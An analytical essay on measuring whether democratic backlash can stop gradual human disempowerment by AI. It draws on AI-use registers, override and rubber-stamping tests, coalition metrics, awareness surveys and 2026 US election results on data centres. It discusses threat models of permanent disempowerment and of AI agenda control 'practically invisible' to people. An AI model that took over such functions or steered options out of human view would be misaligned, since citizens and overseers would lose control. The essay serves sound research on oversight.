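# Indicators that would show whether democratic backlash can check AI-driven disempowerment

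## The dispute and what would count as evidence

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society's main systems through many small handovers to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, ministries and broadcasters hand over one function after another, each time for an ordinary reason such as cost or speed, until people can no longer steer the economy, the government or the culture they live in. The AI systems may do exactly what their owners ask, whereas older accounts of AI catastrophe usually have a powerful system deceiving its makers and seizing control. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the idea under that name. Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is, and much of the disagreement is about whether voters, unions and civic groups would notice what was happening and stop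 it.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and his co-authors give two reasons why large institutions serve people. One is deliberate control, which people exercise by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is dependence. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs staff, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and his co-authors think this dependence matters more than is usually recognized, and that institutions have stayed roughly on people's side only because they needed people in order to run. If AI systems can do the work, people can still vote and choose what to buy, but institutions will have much less reason to respond. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits loses little by ignoring its citizens.

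Delegation, meaning the giving of a function or decision to an AI system when people used to perform it, then feeds on competition. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by a non-profit that gives careers advice, sketches how this might go. A financial firm with AI traders beats its rivals, and a politician with AI advisers wins the election, so the others copy them. Nobody feels disempowered at this stage, because the first adopters are doing well. Later a corporate board overrules its AI and watches the share price fall, or officials find that they no longer understand a public service well enough to change it. The harm becomes visible late, when undoing the handover already costs a lot. (80,000 Hours is itself very unsure how likely any of this is.)

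David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, since countries that allowed freedom and property grew faster. On this view, an unemployed citizen is a nuisance to the state, with free time and an income that depends on lobbying for a bigger public payment. He said that if 30% or 40% of people were in that position, governments could not tolerate as much protest as they do now and would restrict it. So a strong backlash (organised or electoral opposition that aims to limit, slow or undo the use of AI) might cause the loss of rights its members feared.

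### The objection that people would notice

The obvious reply is that people will resist. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He examines Kulveit's account together with a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and finds that every feedback loop in both makes the risk worse. Neither account has a loop in which harm provokes resistance and resistance slows the harm, so society slides to catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He thinks the history of technology makes that implausible, since people act on what they believe a technology is doing to them, form coalitions, and sometimes change its course.

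Jedlička is right that these scenarios include little conflict, but his criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask in their summary whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily". He claims only that conflict would redirect the path, which might then branch, reverse or jump. He does not claim that the opposition would win, and his list of neglected social mechanisms includes lock-in, which works against the opposition.

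Tom Davidson, who has also worked on how small groups might use AI to stage coups, raises different doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post he describes as very rough notes. He argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax any income the AIs earned at more than half. AI might also produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money would still choose what to consume, and those who chose badly would visibly do worse and be imitated less. Davidson cannot see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were aligned, meaning that the systems pursued what those people actually want. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders, who are few enough to strike a deal with one another. He guesses that everyone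 losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Of Davidson's points, the one about timing bears most directly on backlash. A coup may become apparent only when it is too late to resist, whereas a gradual process gives people years to watch, understand and respond to it with AI's help. Their reasons to respond also grow as things get worse. He concludes that most of the work can wait.

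This settles less about democratic backlash than it seems to. Davidson agrees that once labour loses its value, states lose a reason to put citizens first, and he accepts that power could then drift to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He classifies that outcome as concentration of power, but voters and union members would still be disempowered, and a backlash that ended there would have failed. The timing argument does support the view that backlash can work, but it assumes that people remain able to respond while their understanding improves. Kulveit and his co-authors think this ability declines as understanding grows.

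Davidson also made the best case he could against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. The elites who would have to coordinate number in the hundreds and distrust one another. He still judged cultural change on that scale unlikely. But the scenario describes a specific way people could fail to notice the danger, which is that few of them ask for the facts even though anyone who asked could get them.

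### What the other side answers

Kulveit mainly objects that replies of this kind assume each system will correct the others. The state is expected to redistribute income if people lose their jobs, while prosperous citizens are expected to keep the state honest and choose better media. Each answer relies on a system that the argument has already put in doubt. In the discussion under Davidson's post, Kulveit pointed out that owning shares and taxing AI both depend on a state that enforces property rights and collects the money, so these replies rely increasingly on the state. He gave the example of the British customs service, which has collected revenue in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, although the monarch no longer has a real say in what it collects or how to spend it.

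Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, when everything already depends on it. A co-author answered for Kulveit that people who lose their savings can go back to work, whereas a pensioner who loses the pension may starve. That seems right to me for pensioners, and most people would be in their position. Davidson's better question was why three systems that begin in good order would not keep one another that way. I do not think anyone in the exchange answered it, and it is hard to see how anyone could without measurement.

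Duvenaud's answer is a prediction about elections that is specific enough to check. He expects fear of job losses to spread and every politician to address it. He told Wiblin that voters will elect the "pro-human" candidate, find that the candidate has no workable way to slow automation, and then elect another who makes the same promise. He expects competition with other countries to constrain governments so much that promises of human oversight achieve little. He compares this with nuclear weapons, which no country put to a referendum. He also told 80,000 Hours that people may see a bad outcome coming and still fail to prevent it, as Europeans did before the First World War. He says one large reason for hope is that trustworthy AI advisers could help citizens coordinate, but he doubts that governments would let the public have advisers good enough to help them organise against the government.

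*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic still, calling it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to check the power of AI and the companies behind it. It argues that free elections have always coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and influence, so a democracy that leaves economic power alone is working normally. But that argument would also rule out the factory laws and progressive taxes that democracies have passed over the objections of owners. The open question is under what conditions democracies pass such laws.

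The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Duvenaud likes to cite kings, who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. A commenter under Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and Louis XVI was guillotined. These cases support the view that people who are losing power notice and resist, but they are an awkward precedent for optimists because the kings lost anyway.

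### Two hypotheses

The dispute is easier to test as a choice between two hypotheses. The first is that opposition limits or undoes important delegations to AI systems before entrenchment, the point after which nobody can realistically reverse them, and that the limits last. The second is that backlash fails or stays symbolic, so functions keep moving to AI systems and stay there even if there are marches, angry polls and election victories.

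*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes several ways human disempowerment could become permanent without any AI system resisting being switched off. Society may come to depend on the systems so heavily that switching them off would itself be catastrophic. Organisations that ever use their human veto may lose out to those that never do. Or the people holding the vetoes may never act together, since each would gain by letting the others go first.

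One complication in applying the hypotheses is the baseline for judging success. David Manheim, commenting on GideonF's post, observed that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably make a company turn off a data centre even now, and that a supermajority could not do it quickly. A test that counts backlash as working only if the public gets what it wants would therefore class almost every political movement as a failure. It is fairer to compare how opposition to AI fares with how opposition fares on other issues, or with how it fared on AI a few years earlier.

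The other complication is that people may not want a reversal, meaning the return of a delegated function from an AI system to people. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good. If he is right and the public agrees, few delegated functions will return to people, but that won't show whether the public could have taken them back. The absence of a reversal is evidence against backlash as a check only where a sizeable group asked for one.

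### The chain that backlash needs

For the first hypothesis to be true through ordinary democratic means, several things have to happen in order.

1. People have to know which functions institutions have handed to AI, or at least feel the effects and attribute them correctly.
2. Their concern has to move votes. This depends on salience, the weight an issue carries when people vote or act, which can be low even when nearly everyone holds the same opinion.
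3. Legislators have to respond with binding rules, and respond because of the pressure. A law that the industry wanted anyway shows little about the power of opinion.
4. The rules have to change what institutions do, and the change has to survive the next budget, lawsuit or election.

The whole sequence is less likely to succeed than any single step in it. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole would succeed about 24% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out routes that bypass some of the steps. For example, a union can win a contract clause without any legislator's help, and a civic group can stop a project in court.

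Unions and civic groups matter at every step of a democratic backlash. Their members often know first which tasks have moved to software, and they can turn out voters, draft bills, and sue when an agency ignores the law. Most of this requires leverage, the ability to damage the interests of a decision-maker who refuses a demand. A strike gives workers leverage because the employer needs them, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to remove that need. Backlash may therefore be able to check disempowerment today but lose that ability later.

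Early victories are harder to interpret because both hypotheses allow backlash to succeed while institutions still depend heavily on human work. The hypotheses differ on what happens as that dependence falls. A union's success in limiting AI is therefore stronger evidence that backlash can check disempowerment if AI could already replace most of the staff than if it can do little of their work.

### Weighing an observation

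An indicator, in this context, is an observable quantity whose value should differ depending on whether backlash works. The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation helps to decide between the hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if backlash works) ÷ P(observation, if backlash fails)

An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 favours neither view. A ratio above 1 favours the view that backlash works, and a ratio below 1 favours the view that it fails. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the updated odds. For example, someone might start at even odds and consider two possible observations. One is a poll in which a large majority wants AI slowed down. The other is a law that returns decisions on welfare benefits from software to caseworkers and is still in effect five years later. The probabilities below are invented.

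| Observation | If backlash works | If backlash fails | Likelihood ratio | Chance that backlash works, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large majority wants AI slowed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| No such majority | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Law passes and lasts five years | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 80% |
| No such law, or it lapses | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 32% |

The poll showing public anger moves the estimate by about one percentage point, because the pessimists expect such polls too. Duvenaud's prediction depends on a public that fears for its jobs and votes accordingly. A poll showing a calm public would be more informative, since anger is almost necessary for a backlash to succeed, though far from sufficient.

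Anger can also benefit parties that may have no plan for AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) reviews research on earlier waves of automation and trade, in which lost income tended to push voters towards anti-establishment populist parties, and generous welfare did not appear to soften the reaction much. Election results, including those of the 2026 US midterms, call for similar caution, because a win for candidates who campaigned against AI fits both Duvenaud's forecast and the optimists'. The two sides disagree about what happens afterwards, when the winners have to write rules, fund enforcement and face the companies' objections.

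The numbers in such a table are judgements, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about them. Writing them down still helps, because it shows whether two people disagree about what happened or about what it means. Ratios from separate observations can be multiplied if the observations are independent, but political events seldom are.

### Existing proposals for measurement

Kulveit and his co-authors want researchers to measure disempowerment as it happens. According to 80,000 Hours, their proposals include metrics for human and AI influence in economic, cultural and political systems, and plans for spotting warning signs. For politics, the proposals identify a quantity worth knowing, the share of influence that people still have over government, but don't specify how to observe it or what value would show that opposition was succeeding.

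Measures of AI use are easier to collect, but on their own they don't show whether people have lost control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* uses programming as an example. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost control of something important, or they may simply be getting more done. The post suggests adding interviews and other social research on how people in a given sector use the systems. The same ambiguity arises in government, where an agency that drafts most of its letters with AI may still have staff who could take the work back next week, or may have let those staff go.

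In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) address the dispute more directly by asking organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. This check measures whether a reversal is possible, but not whether public pressure could bring one about. To separate the two hypotheses, a political metric has to record who asked for a limit on AI, what the institution did in response, and whether the change was still in place some years later.

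## Public awareness of functions handed to AI

To measure whether people know which functions institutions have handed to AI, researchers need a list of those functions to check survey answers against. If 40% of respondents believe that software helps decide welfare claims, for example, researchers can't tell whether those respondents are right without knowing whether their country uses software this way. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands each publish something close to such a list, but only for government.

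### What the public registers cover and omit

The US federal AI use case inventory is the largest of its kind. The law requires most federal agencies to report their uses of AI, and the 2025 edition, completed in April 2026, has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). These include plans and discontinued systems. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The growth rate is uncertain because sources use different totals for 2024. Government Executive reports 105% growth in a year, from a 2024 total of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, which is consistent with the total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal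 Agencies*.

Brookings also sorted entries by purpose, which is more useful for writing a survey. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses (52% of its total) support service delivery and benefits processing. The Justice Department reports 170 uses in law enforcement, Homeland Security reports 86, and Veterans Affairs has 166 in health and medical services.

The inventory has large gaps. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, and other agencies omit AI in national security systems. The inventory also leaves out whatever AI the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, deployed. The Justice Department acknowledges that its own list is incomplete because of legal limits on sharing information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

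The inventory also has a less obvious gap in its coverage of ordinary office work. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses that an agency can report once, however many of its offices have them, so the inventory may not show how widely AI has taken on these tasks. They include writing first drafts, summarising long reports, sorting incoming email and generating code. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that an official from the same office said more than three quarters of the main federal agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

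The entries that matter most to the public are probably the 445 that agencies labelled high-impact. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag AI that controlled or significantly influenced certain outcomes, but the Trump administration narrowed the label to AI that is the principal basis for them. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their flag, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. Asking whether AI is part of a decision would also suit a record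 of delegation better, because an AI system can shape a decision for years as one input among several. Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about managing risk.

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), public bodies fill in a template for each algorithmic tool and publish it on the government's website. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record when a tool has a significant influence on a decision with public effect, or deals directly with the public. Significant influence includes scoring and triage, so a tool that only sorts claims for a human caseworker counts. Civil servants' use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings does not count, nor do models that forecast demand for a service. The duty applies only to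 central government, not to local councils or police forces.

The number of British records has grown quickly from a low base. There were 59 in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by the time of *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site. The latest count, on the government's index page *Document type*, is 155. Departments met a target of publishing every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, but the target did not cover the agencies and other public bodies attached to them. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* mentions a March 2026 evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust, but does not give the findings, which would be more useful here than the number of records.

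Dutch public bodies had published 1,450 descriptions of algorithms by 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Only 41 describe high-risk AI systems, while 653 describe "impactful" algorithms and 757 describe other kinds. Many of the algorithms are simpler than what most people mean by AI. Amsterdam has 69 entries and Utrecht 45, while Maastricht has joined without publishing anything and Gouda has not joined. Only two of the 25 regional health services have published an entry. The Dutch data protection authority's *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) explains that coverage is uneven because registration is hardly compulsory, so the public can look up only a selection.

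The Netherlands is unusual in having outside estimates of how much is missing from its public algorithm register. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. They reported 433, of which 5% were in the register. The Open State Foundation, a campaign group, estimated in *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) that the register covered about 2% of impactful algorithms. The register has grown a lot since then, so neither figure is current, but the auditors' method would work anywhere. A register's count is much more informative once someone has asked a sample of offices what they use and checked how much of it is registered.

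Functions that private organisations hand to AI are even harder to list. The Dutch authority reports that employers' use of AI in recruitment is rising sharply, yet the public has only a limited view of which systems exist and which organisations use them. A register entry is therefore good evidence that a use exists, but researchers can't rule out a use because it is missing from the register.

### Why adoption figures mislead

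NASA's entries in the US federal inventory of AI uses rose from 18 to 425 in one year. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research and development uses it had not reported before, and that its actual use had not changed much. The federal total can therefore rise because agencies report more of their AI uses, even if they have not handed more functions to AI.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that adoption figures don't show whether people have lost control, and better paperwork would not change that. A translation tool that lets a caseworker talk to a claimant counts as one use, and so does a score that the caseworker approves without opening the file. The same ambiguity affects dashboards such as *Tracking AI Influence*, which gathers metrics of AI's role across society.

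The post suggests looking at what the people involved can still do. They are more disempowered if they can no longer predict how a system will behave, if they report losing control, or if they are "rubber-stamping" its decisions (approving them without real scrutiny). An investigator can test for rubber-stamping by sending the human overseers some cases that they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. In a benefits office, the investigator could take old files, attach a recommendation that contradicts the evidence, and mix them into the normal queue. The staff would not know which files were tests, and the investigator would withdraw each one before it affected a claimant.

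Override rates are easier to collect, because many offices already record when staff reject a recommendation. Boudreaux proposes them in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks a system has authority over. He is interested in trends more than levels, but an override rate can fall either because the system has improved or because reviewers have become careless. Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors and never override a correct recommendation. They then override the system in 6% of cases. That rate would fall to 1.2% if the system improved until it erred in only 2% of cases and reviewers stayed equally alert, or if the system stayed the same and reviewers caught only 12% of its errors.

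Planted cases help distinguish the two explanations, since alert reviewers would still catch about 60% of them and careless ones about 12%. A commenter under the post, who has co-written work on failures of oversight, noted that these tests mostly use mistakes that are easy to anticipate and stage. They also miss institutional reasons for inaction. An overseer may spot an error but stay quiet for fear of liability, or report it and wait months for a response. A fuller test would therefore follow a flagged case until someone changed the decision.

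Governments could include in their AI registers how often staff overrule a system and how long they spend on each case, but at present they don't ask for this information. The US inventory has fields for testing, staff training, fail-safes and appeals in high-impact uses, but not for either of these measures.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux analyze the structure of the decision with a model from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective choices. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The model's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

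A five-member panel that decides by majority illustrates these. Any three members can settle a case, so an all-human panel has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three people from five. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace human members.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
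| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Replacing the first person with an AI removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold four of the five seats. With two AI members, the panel would still look safely human by headcount because people keep their majority, but they can win without an AI vote only if all three agree. The minimal coalition has three members in every row, so the size metric would not show this change.

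Moon and Boudreaux call replacing members in this way AI enfranchisement, one of their three pathways. In the second, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the panel shrinks from five people to three, two are enough to decide, and the size metric captures this change. In the third, agenda control, AI systems determine which options reach the people who vote. Boudreaux describes this as "practically invisible", because people don't notice when an option has been left out.

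Whether the metrics detect agenda control depends on which choices the analyst counts. If software selects three of 40 possible remedies for a panel of five people to consider, ten all-human coalitions can still decide among those three, but none can decide among all 40, because even a unanimous panel cannot adopt a remedy that the software left out. Software also limits what people consider when it does everyday tasks such as summarizing reports and sorting email, and both are among the uses that US agencies can report collectively.

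Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This has to be interpreted alongside the composition metric, because five people who must all agree also form a single minimal coalition, yet humans would still be in control.

The bigger difficulty is that a membership list can misrepresent who is deciding. If the panel's two AI members always agree and one of its three human members always copies them, the AI systems effectively have three of the five votes, as in the last row of the table, even though humans hold most of the seats. The coalition model therefore depends on the rubber-stamping test to establish which human members still exercise any judgement.

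### Scoring awareness, with a correction for guessing

Citizens might know that an appeals panel uses AI, even though they can't be expected to know the panel's coalition structure. A survey can check this awareness one function at a time, using questions that name the institution and the task, such as "As far as you know, does the tax authority use AI to choose which returns to inspect?" A follow-up can ask whether a member of staff has to review the result. General questions are much less useful. For example, the UK government's tracker survey of attitudes to data and AI asks whether people have heard of AI and could explain it, but almost everyone has heard of it.

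Even specific questions invite guessing. Someone who assumes that governments use AI for everything will answer yes each time and seem very well informed. The remedy is to include invented uses. Suppose a share *c* of people really know about a use, and the rest say yes at the rate *f* at which people "recognise" an invented one. The observed share of yes answers, *h*, is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*, which rearranges to:

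corrected awareness = (*h* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

If 40% of people say they recognise a real use and 25% say they recognise an invented one, corrected awareness is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 20%, so half of the apparent awareness was guesswork. The result depends heavily on the choice of invented item. If only 10% had said they recognised it, the corrected figure would be 33%, and if 35% had, it would be about 8%.

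The formula assumes that uninformed people find the real and the invented use equally plausible. A survey should therefore include several invented uses that match the real ones in topic and tone. These are hard to devise, because some office may well already use AI in that way without having registered it. It is safer to invent a named programme and ask the relevant agency to confirm that it has nothing similar than to rely on a use's absence from the register.

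The correction also increases sampling error. With separate groups of 1,000 people for the real and the invented item, the 20% estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. A change between two such surveys would have to exceed roughly seven points to be distinguishable from sampling error, so researchers will learn little from small annual changes.

### What surveys have found

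The best recent British evidence is *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. About 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% had heard of AI for assessing eligibility for welfare benefits. The British transparency policy gives this second function as an example of what departments must disclose.

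Those figures measure whether people had heard of a technology, not whether they knew that their own government uses it. In the same survey, 93% of respondents had heard of driverless cars, when hardly anyone in Britain could ride in one. News coverage probably explains much of the difference in awareness between policing and welfare uses. The welfare figure may also be too high. If 10% of respondents would have claimed to know of an invented use, corrected awareness would be about 9%.

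American surveys have more often asked what AI should do than whether people know what it already does. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,023 US adults how large a role AI should have in various tasks. About 70% accepted at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61% did so for identifying suspects in a crime. Neither figure shows whether respondents knew that agencies already use AI in these ways. But the figures suggest that some people would be content with these uses if they learned of them, so greater awareness need not produce more opposition. Pew did ask about awareness of AI in hiring in December 2022, and 61% of about 11,000 adults had heard nothing at all about employers using it. That result is too old to describe the public now, but it would be a good baseline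 if Pew repeated the question.

In an earlier British study, BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, participants had almost no awareness of algorithms in the public sector. Only a few recalled the one that graded A-level students in 2020 after the pandemic cancelled their exams, which had made national news for favouring pupils at private schools. People seem to learn about a delegated function much more often when it goes wrong in public than from an official record.

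### What the results would say about backlash

Low awareness today is only weak evidence that backlash fails, because the public could start out ignorant whether backlash works or fails. The trend should be more informative. Suppose corrected awareness of AI in welfare decisions has a 50% chance of rising from 10% to 40% over three years if backlash works, and a 30% chance if it fails. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier table.) The rise would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, which would move the chance that backlash works from 50% to 63%. The absence of a rise would have a ratio of about 0.7, which would move the chance from 50% to 42%. Either shift is larger than the one from a poll showing general anger.

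The estimate could also shift depending on which functions people learn about. If, while offices still have staff who can do the job, people become aware of AI systems that work smoothly, that favours the view that the public can respond in time. If awareness rises only after scandals, that supports the pessimists, because the handovers that worry them are mostly successful ones. The worst result for backlash would be if awareness of high-impact uses stayed flat while audits showed those uses multiplying.

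Most citizens may not need to know which functions have been handed to AI, provided that someone who can act on their behalf does. Reporters at FedScoop noticed how few high-impact uses the US health department reported, and outside analysts questioned the 110 that agencies had ruled out. A survey of the public would miss this scrutiny. Researchers could usefully put the same questions, including those about invented uses, to welfare advisers, local journalists, union representatives and legislators' staff. High awareness in those groups would make low public awareness much less worrying.

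Another objection to measuring awareness is that people can resist a harm without knowing that AI caused it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for checking welfare payments, issued false debts. Someone who receives a demand for money they don't owe has good reason to dispute it, whether a clerk or a program produced the figure. Enough disputes can end a policy even if few of the complainants understand how it works. On this view, the chain can begin with the harm, without public awareness of AI's role.

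The objection holds for harms that are visible, shared and easy to trace to an office. It is weaker when each person sees only an ordinary refusal. A rejected job applicant cannot tell whether the same software turned down thousands of similar people, and a claimant whose file never reached a caseworker may blame a backlog. Misplaced blame can also produce the wrong remedy. If voters think officials are lazy, they may get more staff or a stricter minister while the scoring system stays in place. Where delegation causes no noticeable harm, as in the early stages of gradual disempowerment, people can resist only the delegation itself, and only if they know about it.

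An experiment could measure how much it matters whether people know that AI is involved in a decision. A benefits agency could randomly choose half of the claimants it refuses and tell them, accurately, that software had scored their application and how staff had used the score. The other half would get the usual letter, with the same right to appeal and the same explanation on request. Researchers would compare how many people in each group appealed, what they asked for, and whether their appeals led anyone to examine the software. If both groups appealed equally often, and their complaints were equally likely to lead to an examination of the software, awareness would deserve little weight as an indicator for that function. If only the informed group challenged the software itself, ordinary complaints would be a poor substitute for awareness. The agency would need to repeat the experiment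 with a system that performs well, because that is where ordinary complaints are most likely to be inadequate.

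## Concern about AI as a force in elections

Most American voters oppose new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. That opposition affects elections only insofar as people vote because of it, and the US midterms of 3 November 2026 provide the best evidence so far of how many do. Candidates for governor and senator campaigned on the issue, and dozens of towns voted on it directly. The share of voters who told pollsters it mattered ranged from under 1% to 56%, depending on the question.

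### Opinion and salience in the polls

Opinion is easier to measure than salience. In a September New York Times/Siena University poll of 1,503 likely voters, 61% opposed building data centres for AI in the US and 34% supported it, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*. Pollsters find more opposition when they ask about the respondent's own community. An August survey described in The Conversation found 65% opposed, and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports 76% in NBC News' exit poll.

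To measure salience, pollsters need to find out how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. The strictest method is to ask voters for their single most important issue, ideally without offering a list, so that an issue counts only if it comes to mind first. A looser method is to read out a list and let voters call as many issues important as they like. In exit polls, pollsters can also ask people who have just voted whether a particular issue was a factor.

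On the strictest measure, fewer than 1% of the Siena respondents said that AI or data centres would matter most to their vote, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important when asked about 16 issues one at a time, which put it eleventh. In NBC's exit poll, 23% called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, which together make the widely quoted 56%.

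These results are compatible, because only Siena made voters choose among the issues. Adding up Pew's percentages shows that the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important, so AI's 44% was a little below average. Someone whose electricity bill has jumped could truthfully tell NBC that data centres were a major factor and tell Siena that the economy mattered most.

Timing probably explains less of the gap than wording does. Seven weeks passed between the two polls, and concern had been rising for months. In September, 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the share in December (Boudreau, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, 2026). But when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people after the election what had driven their votes, AI came last at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). If a late surge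 had produced NBC's figure, Cygnal should have found some of it too.

NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so nobody can tell which one voters had in mind. And when an interviewer asks whether a much-discussed issue influenced them, people may say yes even if it didn't. Asking the same question repeatedly over time would be more useful than any of these single figures. If the share of voters naming AI unprompted rose from under 1% to 10% by the 2028 election, the issue's salience would really have increased, whereas a rise in the "major factor" share might only reflect more news coverage.

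A choice experiment avoids asking people to explain their own votes. Researchers show each respondent two invented candidates, assign the candidates' party and policies at random, and ask which one the respondent would choose. The random assignment means that a simple difference gives the effect of any one policy:

effect = share choosing candidates with the policy − share choosing candidates without it

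To take invented figures, if candidates who would pause data centre construction won 54% of the time and those who would not won 46%, the policy would raise a candidate's win rate by eight points. Other candidates in the same experiment could promise to return benefit decisions from software to caseworkers, which would show whether voters care as much about delegating decisions to software as about data centres. The main weakness is that respondents read every candidate's position, while many real voters never learn these positions.

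### What voters decided in November

Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them and rejected 13 that would have supported construction, so the common description of this as 40 restrictions passing is slightly wrong. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals but show the same overall result.

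Sources also disagree about Ohio, which had more of these measures than any other state. The Conversation refers to an "outright ban on data center construction in Ohio", but the bans were municipal. A proposed statewide ban on large data centres did not qualify for the November ballot, according to WYSU's *Ohio Ballot Board OKs language that puts Issue 3, or photo ID* (2026), and the only statewide issue the Ballot Board approved was on photo identification for voters. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 21 local measures in 18 communities, along with several recalls of officials. Eleven communities adopted bans, eight of which apply only above a certain power demand, usually 25 megawatts. The campaign for a statewide ban is now aiming for 2027. By mid-November it had collected roughly 150,000 signatures and needed more than 459,000, according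 to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

The 40 results had real consequences and are strong evidence of voters' opinions, but they are weaker evidence of how much the issue matters to voters. A ballot measure covers a single question, so a voter who cares only mildly can oppose a data centre without giving up anything else. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters supported a ban that began with 336 valid signatures in a city of 8,197 registered voters. The city council had refused to put the ban to a vote, claiming that the organisers needed 820 signatures, until the state's Supreme Court ruled that 128 were enough, as Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* explains.

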